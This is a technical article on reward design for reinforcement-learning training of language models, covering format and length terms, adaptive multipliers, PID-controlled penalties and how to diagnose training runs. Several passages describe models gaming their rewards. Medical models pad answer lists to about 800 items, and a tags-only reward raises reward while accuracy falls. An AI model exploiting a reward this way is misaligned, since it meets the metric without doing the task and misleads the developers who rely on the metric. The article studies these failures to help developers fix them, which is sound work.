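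Sometimes a format term raises the reward curve but has little effect on accuracy. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained medical models on a reward that weighted correctness and format equally. Rewards jumped early as most of the models learned the format, then climbed slowly. In a run on multiple-choice questions, final accuracy was 39.3% with the format term and 39.6% without it.

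Developers can keep format learning out of the total reward curve by teaching the format before reinforcement learning begins. In *Segmentation before Answering* (2026), the model had already learned its tags, and its format reward was high from the start. The later rise in total reward therefore came from accuracy, which went from about 0.35 to over 0.55.

A format reward is more useful when format errors prevent the model from doing the task. The agents in *Agent World Model* (2026) act by calling tools, and a malformed call is an invalid action. Without a format reward, the format error rate was still above 20% after 50 steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. With one, errors soon became rare and rollouts took about 27% less time.

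### Format as the only reward

Two experiments that rewarded only format had nearly opposite results. In the first, a small open testbed, the developer used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked for step-by-step work and a final answer in tags. One run rewarded only the tags. Another rewarded only correctness, and counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. A third rewarded both, with weights of 0.3 for tags and 0.7 for correctness. The table gives the share of responses with tags, followed by the share whose last number was the right answer.

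| Reward | Start | Step 20 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags only | 43.8%, 22.8% | 96.8%, 6.0% | 100%, 2.5% |
| Correctness only | 39.0%, 25.8% | 15.5%, 33.5% | 6.2%, 33.5% |
| Both | 39.0%, 25.8% | 64.5%, 22.3% | 83.8%, 32.5% |

Rewarding only the tags nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve the problems. The developer attributes this to the advantages all being zero once every response has tags, which leaves nothing to protect accuracy. That explains why accuracy never recovered, but most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, when some responses still lacked tags. During those steps, a wrong answer in tags earned the same reward as a correct one. The model may have drifted towards answers that were easy to tag and skipped the working that a 0.5B model needs.

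The model trained with both terms improved at both format and correctness, so a format term doesn't necessarily prevent the model from learning correctness. But the total reward was misleading early on, because it rose from 0.381 to 0.435 in the first 20 steps while correctness fell. After weighting, tags added 0.077 and correctness subtracted 0.023. Over the whole run, tags supplied about 70% of the increase. These results come from one random seed.

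In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a format reward that was 1 if the response had a box containing a valid mathematical expression, whether or not the expression was correct. For about 15 steps, accuracy rose as fast as it did with a reward for correct answers, and those steps produced about 85% of the improvement. Accuracy then barely changed through step 100.

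To get past the plateau, they added a length term that also needs no answer key:

$$r_{\text{len}}=\begin{cases}1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x\le p\\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & \text{if } x>p\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the response's length as a share of the 3,072-token limit, and $p$ is 0.5. The term is highest at 1,536 tokens and falls to −1 at the limit. A badly formatted response can't score above zero, whatever its length. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

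| Starting model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

Xin and colleagues report that format and length together reach over 90% of the performance of correctness training on every model. But this percentage compares final scores, which include what the model could already do before training. Format and length achieved 78% of correctness training's improvement for the 72B model, 85% for OctoThinker and 88% for Mathstral. Format alone achieved 59% for OctoThinker and 44% for Mathstral. Most of the 7B Qwen model's lead over correctness training comes from just two extra problems on AIME 2024 and two on AMC 2023.

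### Why format helped one model and ruined another

A format reward carries no information about which answer is right, so it can only change how well the model uses the ability it has. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already solve 94% of the problems in MATH-500 when given 64 attempts at each. Xin and colleagues expect little gain for a model without such ability.

Much of their early gain probably came from the grader being able to parse more of the answers. In a comparison on MATH-500, format-only training raised the share of well-formed responses from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. Assuming only well-formed responses can be marked correct, accuracy among them rose only from 71% to 73%. Training on correctness raised that figure to 78%.

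Such a gain wasn't possible in the testbed. Its accuracy measure takes the last number in the response, with or without tags, so adding tags to a correct solution doesn't raise the score.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also had less to change, because it already used the format in 96.3% of its responses. At that rate, about 74% of groups of eight are entirely well-formed (if compliance is similar across problems), and a format reward has no effect on them. This probably contributed to the plateau. The 0.5B model started at 43.8% and had to change its responses much more. The models also differ in size and mathematical training, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

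### Format requirements inside the correctness term

A correctness term can contain a hidden format reward if it counts only answers in the required place. The testbed's developer tested three ways of extracting answers on 500 responses, using a language model to identify each response's final answer. Its answers had matched the developer's own labels on 48 of 50 responses. The F1 scores below fall when a method credits wrong answers or misses correct ones, and a perfect method scores 1.

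The developer then trained a model with each method as its reward. The third column shows accuracy as scored by the judge when the model always chooses its most likely next token. The final column shows last-number accuracy when tokens are sampled randomly, as in training.

| Extraction method | F1 as a measure | Judged accuracy after training | Sampled accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
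| Last number in the response | 0.938 | 32% | 32.5% |
| Right number anywhere | 0.813 | 46% | 34.3% |
| Number inside the tags | 0.473 | 48% | 28.2% |
| No training | – | 46% | 26.5% |

The last-number method measured accuracy best but was the worst for training, according to the judge. The model trained with it solved 16 of 50 problems, while the untrained model solved 23. This result is surprising but weak, because each method had only one run and, under random sampling, the last-number run came second of the three and beat the untrained model.

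In the run that rewarded numbers inside tags, most of the apparent progress in mathematics came from the model learning to use the tags. Accuracy by the run's own measure rose from 10% to 27%. But the share of responses with tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%, and accuracy among those responses rose only from 24% to 30%.

*What Broke & Why* gives a reason not to copy the testbed's ranking. In one of its evaluations, a trained Qwen3 model looked broken because it reached a 512-token limit before giving its answer, and the program took a number from the middle of the reasoning instead. With a longer limit, visible reasoning turned off and only boxed answers accepted, the model scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for the original model. The last number is a good guess at the answer when a response is complete, but requiring a boxed answer makes incomplete responses easier to detect.

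### The case for fewer terms

Extra reward terms can hide failure, which is a reason to use as few as possible. Pradipta's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, argues for doing so. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K problems with three reward designs, using five random seeds for each. All three designs give a score of zero to a response with the wrong format.

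| Term | Simple | Cosine | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Format | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Length | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Avoiding repetition | – | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Words such as "First" and "Next" | – | – | 0.1 |
| **Mean accuracy on GSM8K** | **48.4%** | **22.8%** | **29.9%** |

The simple design improved steadily in all five runs, while three of the five cosine runs collapsed. Five seeds per design is more than most experiments on reward terms use, so the gap is probably not due to chance. It's fair to conclude that the two richer designs worked badly for this model with these training settings.

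The results don't show that the number of terms caused the problem, and the five-term design did better than the four-term one. Pradipta added the length and repetition terms together, changed the weights at the same time, and did no runs that removed one term at a time. The lower format weight is an unlikely cause, since all the trained models used the format almost perfectly. Pradipta attributes the problem to conflicting gradients but doesn't measure them.

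The length term is a more likely cause. Pradipta describes it as penalizing short wrong answers and encouraging the model to write more. As printed, it rises from 0.8 to 1.8 for correct answers as they approach 500 tokens, and from −0.9 to −0.1 for wrong ones. Longer answers therefore score higher whether they are right or wrong. As with length penalties, the small weight of 0.1 does little to limit the term's effect in groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Responses averaged 412 tokens under the cosine design and 287 under the simple one, and Pradipta saw the model producing long text with little content.

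The averages also combine very different runs. If the three collapsed cosine runs scored close to zero, the other two must have averaged about 57%, better than the simple design. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Nearly every response under the complete design contained step words, and responses with step words were reportedly correct 48–52% of the time, yet overall accuracy was 29.9%.

Jayadas and colleagues found that the simplest reward, exact match, did worst. After at most 180 steps, their models averaged 27.1% exact matches on seven benchmarks with that reward, 30.5% with partial credit, and 30.7% with partial credit and the 0.1 for format. The exact-match reward came last with all three seeds. If the three rewards were equally good, the chance of this would be one in 27 for a reward chosen in advance, or one in nine for any of the three. The team also picked each run's best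 checkpoint using the same benchmarks, which makes small gaps less reliable.

Their likely explanation is that exact matches were so rare that most groups of five rollouts had equal scores and gave no training signal. Partial credit gives a nearly right answer a higher score than a useless one. The 0.1 reward for format may have helped the model finish its answers. On questions that needed several searches, 5.0% of rollouts ended without an answer when the format reward was added to partial credit, compared with 12.7% for partial credit alone and 22.8% for exact match.

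### When the format has room for more answers

Some formats let a model raise its score by giving more answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained medical models to produce ranked lists of possible answers, since doctors often consider several diagnoses. One reward gave full marks if the reference answer appeared anywhere in the list. Another gave $1/r$, where $r$ was the position of the first correct item. Neither reward penalized extra items at the end.

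Under the first reward, four of the six starting models came to write lists averaging about 770 to 830 items, while the other two averaged five or six. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suspect that the long lists came from repetition and a falling chance of stopping. Repeating an item neither raises nor lowers the reward.

They tried multiplying the reward by a penalty on the number of items, $L$:

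$$\max\big(0,\ 1-\lambda(L-1)\big)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.3, the penalty shrank the lists to an average of 1.2 to 1.4 items, nearly back to single answers. The share of lists that contained a correct answer, according to a judge model, fell from 57–66% to 27–34%.

The arithmetic shows why. Let $c_k$ be the chance that the first $k$ items include the reference answer. A list of $k$ items then has an expected reward of $c_k(1-\lambda(k-1))$. Adding a second item pays only if

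$$c_2(1-\lambda)>c_1$$

At $\lambda=0.3$, a second item is worth adding only if it raises the chance of success by at least 43%, for example from 20% to 28.6%. A third has to raise it by another 75%, which is rarely possible if the model puts its best guesses first. A list of five or more items scores zero even if it contains the answer.

A weaker penalty was still too strong. With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and the reward based on position, Qwen2.5-7B's lists shrank from 4.7 items to 1.5, and accuracy fell from 55.0% to 36.0%. The same model improved on multiple-choice and single-answer questions. A penalty that began only after about five items would discourage lists of 800 without penalizing a second guess, but Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested only penalties that start with the second item.

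## Why policies swing back and forth, and how to damp the swings

In some training runs, answers get shorter until accuracy drops, grow back, and then get shorter again. In an *oscillation* like this, a quantity such as mean length repeatedly crosses the same level, at fairly regular intervals and by more than chance would produce. You need to see at least two full cycles to be reasonably sure that a run is oscillating.

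Other patterns can look like swings on a short plot. In a length collapse, length falls and stays down, as it did in most of Lee and colleagues' sweep. In a single dip, a quantity falls and recovers once, as accuracy did early in GDPO's runs. Sampling noise also moves a curve up and down. If a batch has 64 prompts, and typical answer lengths vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 1,600 tokens, the batch average varies by about 200 tokens across steps even if the model doesn't change. Averaging over ten steps cuts this to about 63 tokens but barely affects a slow cycle.

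Fixed reward weights need not produce cycles. They give training a single quantity to increase, the average total reward, and small enough steps never lower it. To cycle, the model would have to return to an earlier behaviour and therefore to an earlier, lower reward. This argument isn't exact for GRPO, because dividing by each group's standard deviation changes the direction of the update. Large steps or optimiser momentum can also overshoot. A much more direct cause of cycles is a weight that changes in response to the model's behaviour, with a lag.

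### A penalty that peaks too late

A developer who wants answers to average 2,000 tokens can't know in advance what weight on the length penalty will achieve that. Developers usually adjust the weight during training, raising it while answers are too long and lowering it while they are too short. A weight adjusted this way is called a *multiplier*, after the Lagrange multipliers of constrained optimisation.

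Let $x$ be the mean length above the budget, as a share of the budget, and $m$ the multiplier. A simple model of training is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-a(x-x_0)-km,\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=bx$$

where time is in training steps. Without a penalty, the length drifts towards $x_0$ at a rate $a$. The penalty pushes it down with strength $k$, and $b$ sets how fast the multiplier reacts. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

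$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}+a\frac{dx}{dt}+bkx=0$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with friction $a$ and stiffness $bk$. The length swings around the budget when $a^2<4bk$, with a period of $2\pi/\sqrt{bk-a^2/4}$ steps. With $a=0.1$, $k=1$ and $b=0.01$, the period is about 73 steps.

The swings happen because the multiplier adds up past excesses. It grows as long as answers are over the target length, so it peaks just as they reach the target, when the penalty should be easing off. Answers then keep getting shorter, and the multiplier falls only once they are too short.

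Friction usually makes these swings die away. With the settings above, a model that starts 1,000 tokens over budget with the multiplier at zero falls to 163 tokens under budget at step 36, then rises to 27 over at step 73. On a noisy plot, that would look like one shallow dip. The table gives other settings, all with $k=1$ and the same start.

| Setting | What length does |
|---|---|
| a = 0.1, b = 0.01 | 163 tokens under budget at step 36, then 27 over at step 73 |
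| a = 0.1, b = 0.04 | 444 under at step 16, then 197 over at step 32 |
| a = 0.01, b = 0.01 | 854 under at step 31, then back to budget around step 94 and 93 over at step 109 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.0025 | Never under budget, with half the excess gone by step 34 |

In the third setting, the swings shrink after the first cycle because the multiplier can't go below zero. Friction is so weak that they should otherwise last for many cycles. Once the multiplier reaches zero, only their own slow drift makes answers longer, so the length takes about 60 steps to climb back and arrives with little momentum. An adaptive length penalty is therefore more likely to produce one deep dip in length than a regular wave.

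Delay can keep the swings going. In the first setting, if a change in the multiplier takes about 12 steps to affect length, the swings no longer shrink, and they repeat about every 80 steps. Such delays arise when the training program generates rollouts with an older copy of the model or sets the weight from an average over many past steps. ACOER, for example, lowers its weight only when accuracy has fallen over the last 100 steps.

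### Adding a response to the current error

A slower multiplier avoids the overshoot but takes longer to bring length down, as the last row of the table shows. A better solution is to make the multiplier respond to the change in length as well:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=bx+c\frac{dx}{dt}$$

Adding this up over time gives $m=b\int x\,dt+cx$, so the multiplier contains a part proportional to the current excess, which shrinks as soon as answers get shorter. The friction in the spring equation rises from $a$ to $a+kc$. In the example, $c=0.1$ raises it to 0.2. Since $0.2^2=4\times0.01$, this is the smallest friction that prevents swinging, called critical damping. If the proportional part acts from the first step, the excess halves about every seven steps and length never goes under budget.

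This view comes from Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. They worked on robots that have to earn reward while keeping a cost, such as collisions, under a limit. Plotting the cost and the multiplier during training, they saw the two curves cycling a quarter of a period apart, which is typical of a badly tuned controller that reacts only to accumulated error. They replaced the usual rule with a three-part controller:

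$$m=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,e+K_I\,I+K_D\,d\big)$$

Here $e$ is the cost minus its limit, $I$ is the running sum of $e$ (never below zero), and $d$ is the rise in cost since the last step, or zero if the cost fell. Engineers call this PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

Stooke and colleagues tested a proportional term in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move to goals past hazards. With the ordinary multiplier, cost oscillated or overshot and settled slowly in most of the environments. In one task with a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term with $K_P=1$ damped the oscillations at cost limits from 50 to 200, and the robot still earned good rewards. Across four environments, with four runs per setting, the term reduced total violations over a wide range of integral gains.

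Raising only the integral gain $K_I$ also made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared. But at high gains, the multiplier jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

That remedy may not carry over to a length budget, because the effect of a higher gain depends on where training starts. In the spring model, raising $b$ from 0.01 to 0.04 deepens the first undershoot from 163 tokens to 444 when training starts 1,000 tokens over budget. If training starts on budget and length drifts upwards towards the same $x_0$, the same change lowers the first peak from 546 tokens to 356. A reasoning model usually starts well over its budget, so a high gain risks a deep undershoot.

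In Safety Gym, the derivative term removed overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to its limit. It would be less useful at first with a length budget, because it ignores decreases and so can't stop the initial fall below the budget, only slow the rebound. It is also sensitive to noise, since step-to-step changes in a batch average are mostly chance. Stooke and colleagues had to smooth both the proportional and derivative terms.

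The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. Multiplying the task reward by 10 had the same effect on training as dividing all the controller's settings by 10. Stooke and colleagues removed this dependence by rescaling the cost's gradient to the same size as the reward's. Training then looked almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

A short test run can give rough values for $a$ and $k$ before a developer chooses the gains. In the linear model, fixing the multiplier at $m$ reduces length by $km/a$ in total, with 63% of that drop in the first $1/a$ steps. If a fixed multiplier of 0.05 lowers mean length by half the budget, and 63% of that drop takes 10 steps, then $a$ is 0.1 and $k$ is 1. Real training isn't linear, so these values only hold near the lengths in the test.

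### Token budgets for language models

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, applied an ordinary multiplier to the mean length of a language model's answers. After each batch, the multiplier changes by

$$m\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\Big(m+\eta\Big(\frac{\bar L}{B}-1\Big),\,0,\,M\Big)$$

where $\bar L$ is the batch's mean length, $B$ the budget, $\eta$ the step size and $M$ a cap. A response of length $L$ earns its correctness score minus $m\max(0,\,L/B-1)$. Answers within the budget lose nothing, so the penalty gives the model no reason to shorten them further.

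The cap prevents a short wrong answer from outscoring a long correct one. If responses can't exceed $L_{\max}$ tokens, setting $M=B/(L_{\max}-B)$ is enough. With a budget of 1,500 tokens and a limit of 4,000, the cap is 0.6, and a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 0, the same as a short wrong one. Liu and colleagues used a lower cap of 0.3 for most runs in their tests of the step size, so the same correct answer would score 0.5.

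The textbook version, in which the penalty is $m(L/B-1)$ and an answer under budget earns a bonus, caused a sharp collapse early in training. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with a budget of 550 tokens, mean length fell below 10 tokens and training accuracy dropped from 40% to 8%. Both then recovered. By step 350, the model scored 37.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with 576 tokens per answer, almost the same as the version with the clipped penalty.

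This dip is probably so deep because the multiplier lags. While the multiplier is above zero, the textbook penalty favours shorter answers, however short they already are. When answers are nearly empty, each batch lowers the multiplier by only about $\eta$, so at a step size of 0.002 it would take 150 steps to fall from 0.3 to zero. This run recovered, unlike the runs that collapsed under fixed length rewards, which kept favouring brevity after accuracy had fallen.

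Liu and colleagues report that, with the clipped penalty, length quickly dropped under the budget and stayed near it. The table gives their results for DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged over the same four benchmarks. All the trained versions had a limit of about 4,000 tokens during training and 32,000 during testing, so they can exceed their budgets in the test.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
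|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO on correctness | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Fixed weight of 0.001, budget 1,000 | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| Fixed weight of 0.01, budget 1,000 | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| Fixed weight of 0.05, budget 1,000 | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Multiplier, budget 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 |
| Multiplier, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |

The comparison with fixed weights is the best evidence for adapting the weight. At about the same answer length, accuracy was 5.5 points higher with the multiplier than with a fixed weight of 0.05. This is probably because the multiplier falls once answers fit the budget, so the rest of training can focus on correctness. Shortening the answers still lowered accuracy. On AIME 2024, the model with a budget of 2,000 scored 34.8%, down from 38.8% before training. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 52.2% with a budget of 1,000, compared with 55.0% for GRPO on correctness,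 while its answers shortened from 2,042 tokens to 1,096.

The results for fixed weights are also surprising. LACONIC divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the weight cancels in groups where every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. In those groups, the multiplier only switches the length term on or off, and a weight of 0.001 should favor short answers as strongly as one of 0.05. Yet the smaller weight hardly shortened the answers. Such groups may have been rare in the training data, or the code may differ from the formula. Where such groups are common, leaving out the division would let the multiplier act gradually.

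Liu and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01, and the final models averaged between 47.6% and 48.3% with nearly equal lengths. They also prove that an idealised version of the method converges, but the proof assumes a small step size and a model that fully adapts to each new value of the multiplier before the multiplier changes again. Full adaptation removes the lag that causes the swings. The proof's limit on lost reward, $B/L_{\max}$, is also loose. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, it allows accuracy to be 50 points below the best possible.

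*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same multiplier rule and also penalises only the tokens over the target. It scores correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, then clips the total to between −1 and +1. The clipping was meant to prevent extreme rewards, but it also exempts wrong answers from the length penalty, since they already have the lowest score. A group with only wrong answers therefore gives no signal. The multiplier can rise to 1, at which point a correct answer three times the target length scores −1, the same as a wrong one.

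They compared the adaptive multiplier with a constant weight equal to its starting value. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and target | Before training | Constant weight | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 | 31.5%, 6,635 | 33.9%, 5,873 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 12,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 | 73.5%, 15,953 | 74.6%, 14,428 |
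| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 8,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 | 69.9%, 12,072 | 70.1%, 12,042 |

Adapting the weight helped in the first two cases and made almost no difference in the third. On two general benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the constant weight scored slightly higher at the 12,000-token target (71.2% against 70.4%). The paper's text attributes the constant version's gain to the adaptive one. Only one constant weight was tested per target, so a better choice might have closed the gap in mathematics too.

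In the 1.5B run, the multiplier rose until about step 150, then fell to nearly zero by step 450. Mean length in training dropped from about 9,000 tokens to below 3,000 and settled near 2,000, half the target. Length stayed low after the penalty had nearly disappeared, although under the spring model it should have drifted back up, so training seems to have changed the length that the model prefers even without a penalty. A multiplier that can't go below zero can't push length back up, so a developer who wants the whole budget used would have to start with a higher target or stop training earlier.

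Some methods put the multiplier on accuracy instead. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) minimises length while keeping accuracy above a threshold. Its multiplier grows when accuracy is below the threshold, and a length budget shrinks while accuracy is above it. The model, the multiplier and the budget all adjust to one another, which adds another possible source of lag.

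*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents for several budgets at once, each with its own multiplier. A multiplier rises when the share of attempts that exceed its budget is above an allowed level, and falls when the share is below it. This controls how often the agent exceeds the budget, whereas a rule based on the mean would let many short attempts offset a few very long ones. The method also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because that division would change the gradient that the multiplier is supposed to balance.

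### How good is the evidence for cycles in language models?

There is little published evidence of true cycles in language models. LACONIC's run with a textbook penalty shows one collapse and one recovery, but no second cycle. In LEASH's run, the multiplier rose and fell only once, while length fell and stayed down.

The clearest report of oscillation comes from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*. At the Chinese delivery company Meituan, they trained a 7B model to settle simulated customers' complaints about food orders. The model could offer vouchers, but they wanted it to do so in fewer than 30% of conversations. They compared four ways of handling the cost of the vouchers.

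| Cost control | Conversations with a voucher | Customer satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed weight | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Simple multiplier | 34.5% | – |
| PID-controlled multiplier | 30.8% | 2.74 |

With the simple multiplier, the voucher rate showed a damped oscillation and settled at 34.5%, which was too high. With PID control, the rate ended close to the limit, and satisfaction was the highest of the four. Control was less precise on an easier set of customers, where the same 7B model gave vouchers in 34.6% of conversations. A 14B model trained the same way stayed under 30% on both sets.

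Anyone copying this controller should check the formula. Stooke and colleagues set the multiplier equal to the controller's output, but Gao and colleagues' formula adds the output to the previous multiplier:

$$m\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}\Big(m+K_P\,e+K_I\sum e+K_D\,\Delta e,\;0,\;m_{\max}\Big)$$

Each part is then summed over time once more than its name suggests. The proportional part acts as an integral, the derivative part adds damping, and the integral part sums the error twice. In the spring model, this version settles only if $K_I<(a+kK_D)K_P$. With $a=0.1$, $k=1$, $K_P=0.01$ and no derivative part, $K_I$ has to stay below 0.001, or the swings grow. So gains that work in one version can fail in the other.

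Other fluctuations are easy to mistake for feedback cycles. For example, fresh noise at every step keeps a damped system from fully settling, so response length can keep rising and falling at roughly the system's natural period. Lowering the multiplier's step size lengthens the period of a real feedback cycle, and holding the multiplier constant stops the cycle. If the swings continue while the multiplier is constant, something else is causing them.

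### Changing the budget on purpose

Some developers deliberately make response length rise and fall. A budget or weight on a preset schedule doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so it can't create a feedback loop, although response length may follow the schedule.

Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *SIRI*, moved the maximum response length $L$ smoothly between 16,384 and 8,192 tokens:

$$L=\frac{L_{\max}+L_{\min}}{2}+\frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{2}\cos\frac{2\pi t}{T}$$

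where $t$ is the training step and $T$, the length of a cycle, is 640 steps. A response scores 1 if it reaches the correct answer within the current limit, and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues expected tight limits to remove repetitive reasoning and loose ones to leave room to try new approaches. They ran three cycles and tested the model after the third compression and again after the third expansion. The averages below cover four mathematics benchmarks.

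| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5%, 9,448 tokens | 65.4%, 7,959 tokens |
| One stage at 8K, then one at 16K | 59.1%, 8,092 tokens | 68.9%, 7,714 tokens |
| Third compression | 58.1%, 5,296 tokens | 69.2%, 4,744 tokens |
| Third expansion | 60.0%, 7,954 tokens | 70.7%, 6,711 tokens |

A single compression and expansion gave the 1.5B model most of its accuracy gain, so the extra cycles added little there. The 7B model with shorter outputs is a stronger result, since it was slightly more accurate than the two-stage version and used 39% fewer tokens. But three cycles take 1,920 steps, so the improvement could come from longer training, or from stopping at a point in the cycle when outputs are short, rather than from the cycles themselves. Checkpoints from a run like this are comparable only at the same point in the cycle.

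The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2026) describes a related method called Toggle. Moonshot AI had found that models trained under a strict token budget often kept their reasoning too short on problems that needed more, even when later allowed more tokens. Toggle therefore switches between a budget phase and an unrestricted phase every $m$ training iterations, where $m$ is fixed.

In the budget phase, a correct answer counts only if it fits the problem's length budget. This budget is fixed at the start of training as a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers. It applies only when the model's average accuracy on the problem is above a threshold, so answers to hard problems can still use the full length. In the unrestricted phase, any correct answer counts, up to the maximum length. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, without division by the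 standard deviation.

Toggle cut the output of an earlier model, K2 Thinking, by 25–30% on average, and Moonshot AI describes the effect on performance as negligible. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common. Training only on mathematics and programming also shortened answers on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, with a marginal loss in performance. Comparing Toggle with a permanent budget at several token limits would directly test whether the alternation preserves the model's ability to use extra tokens.

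## Diagnosing a training run term by term

Different causes can produce the same curve. If responses get shorter during a run, a length penalty may be cutting useful reasoning, or the model may be solving more problems and writing fewer long, rambling, failed answers. The steps below separate such causes, starting with numbers the training program already has and moving on to extra gradient calculations and new training runs. A developer can often find the cause before reaching the steps that need more compute.

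### 1. Plot each term without its weight

A training run should log the mean raw score of every reward term at every step, next to the total, because a small weight can hide a term's failure. If a term has a weight of 0.05 and its raw score drops from 1 to 0.5, that lowers the total by only 0.025.

The coding experiments that Hu and colleagues ran for *CorrGRPO* used a reward with seven terms and a maximum of 1.5. A program that runs but fails a test can still earn up to 0.7, with 0.4 for format, syntax, compiling and running, and up to 0.3 for resembling the reference solution. On 228 test problems, GRPO increased the number of programs from a 7B model that ran without errors from 184 to 195, but the number that passed every test rose only from 34 to 36. At the reward's weights, about 70% of the combined gain from these two terms came from the term for running without errors. With a different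 normalisation, 184 programs ran and 55 passed every test.

It also helps to plot each term's standard deviation within groups, because a term stops affecting the update once that deviation reaches zero. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) describes a format reward that levels off early, dominates the total and dilutes the accuracy term. That description fits the curve of the total reward, but it doesn't fit the update once every response in a group gets the same format reward.

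### 2. Split length by correctness and difficulty

Suppose correct answers average 2,000 tokens and wrong ones 5,000. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, mean length falls from 3,800 to 2,900 tokens, even though neither kind of answer has become shorter. This pattern is realistic because models often overthink when they are wrong, as in *OrderGrad* (2026).

Separate length curves for correct and wrong answers remove this effect but introduce another. When the model starts to solve harder problems, the longer solutions to those problems raise the average length of correct answers. You can avoid this by tracking a fixed set of a few hundred problems, sorting them once into difficulty bands by how often the starting model solves them, and plotting length and accuracy for each band.

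Any score that counts only correct answers can be high even when a model solves few problems. Hu and colleagues measured speed only on programs that passed every test. Their 0.5B model had the best speed score, 67.9%, but it solved only nine of the 228 problems, and those were probably easy.

The difficulty of the training data also affects the curves. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, trained Qwen3 models on easy, medium and hard sets of 5,000 problems each. Accuracy changed very differently across the three sets, and the models often wrote more on harder problems. Two runs with the same reward can therefore have different length curves if their training data differs in difficulty.

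Mean response length also hides the extremes. The mean can be 2,000 tokens because every response is about that long, or because half are 200 tokens and half are 3,800. It helps to plot the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the share of responses that hit the token limit, and the share below a floor such as the 500 tokens in Lee and colleagues' collapse criterion. The longest responses matter in their own right when a user samples several answers and has to wait for the slowest. In *OrderGrad*, subtracting 0.2 × length/3,072 from every rollout's reward made GRPO collapse into short outputs. Penalising only the longest rollouts removed the extremely long responses and kept nearly the same chance of solving a problem in several attempts.

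### 3. Count uniform groups and split the advantages

The numbers of all-wrong, all-correct and mixed groups are worth tracking at every step. A length term can dominate groups that are all wrong or all correct, so a rising count of these groups is an early warning.

Then split each advantage into its terms. Term $k$ contributes

$$c_{k,i}=\frac{w_k(r_{k,i}-\bar r_k)}{\sigma_R}$$

to the advantage of rollout $i$, where $\bar r_k$ is the term's mean in the group and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of the total. In the mixed group of four used earlier, the correct answer of 2,000 tokens had an advantage of 1.142, of which 1.027 came from correctness and 0.115 from brevity. For a whole group, the share of term $k$ is

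$$s_k=\frac1G\sum_i c_{k,i}A_i$$

The shares add up to 100% because the advantages have a mean square of 1. In that mixed group, where the correct answers were the longer ones, correctness has a share of 101.4% and brevity has −1.4%. In the all-wrong group, brevity has 100%. The shares should be plotted separately for mixed and uniform groups, since the average of brevity's −1.4% and 100% describes neither group.

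This split can replace a check that takes more compute. *Two is better than one* (2026) studies training without an answer key, using two signals: how well the model's answers agree with each other and how certain the model is. When the signals were added together, certainty had about ten times as much influence on the gradient at each token, leaving agreement with little effect. The paper takes that gradient with respect to the log-probabilities of tokens. On fresh rollouts, it equals the advantage times an averaging factor, so stored scores are enough to compute it.

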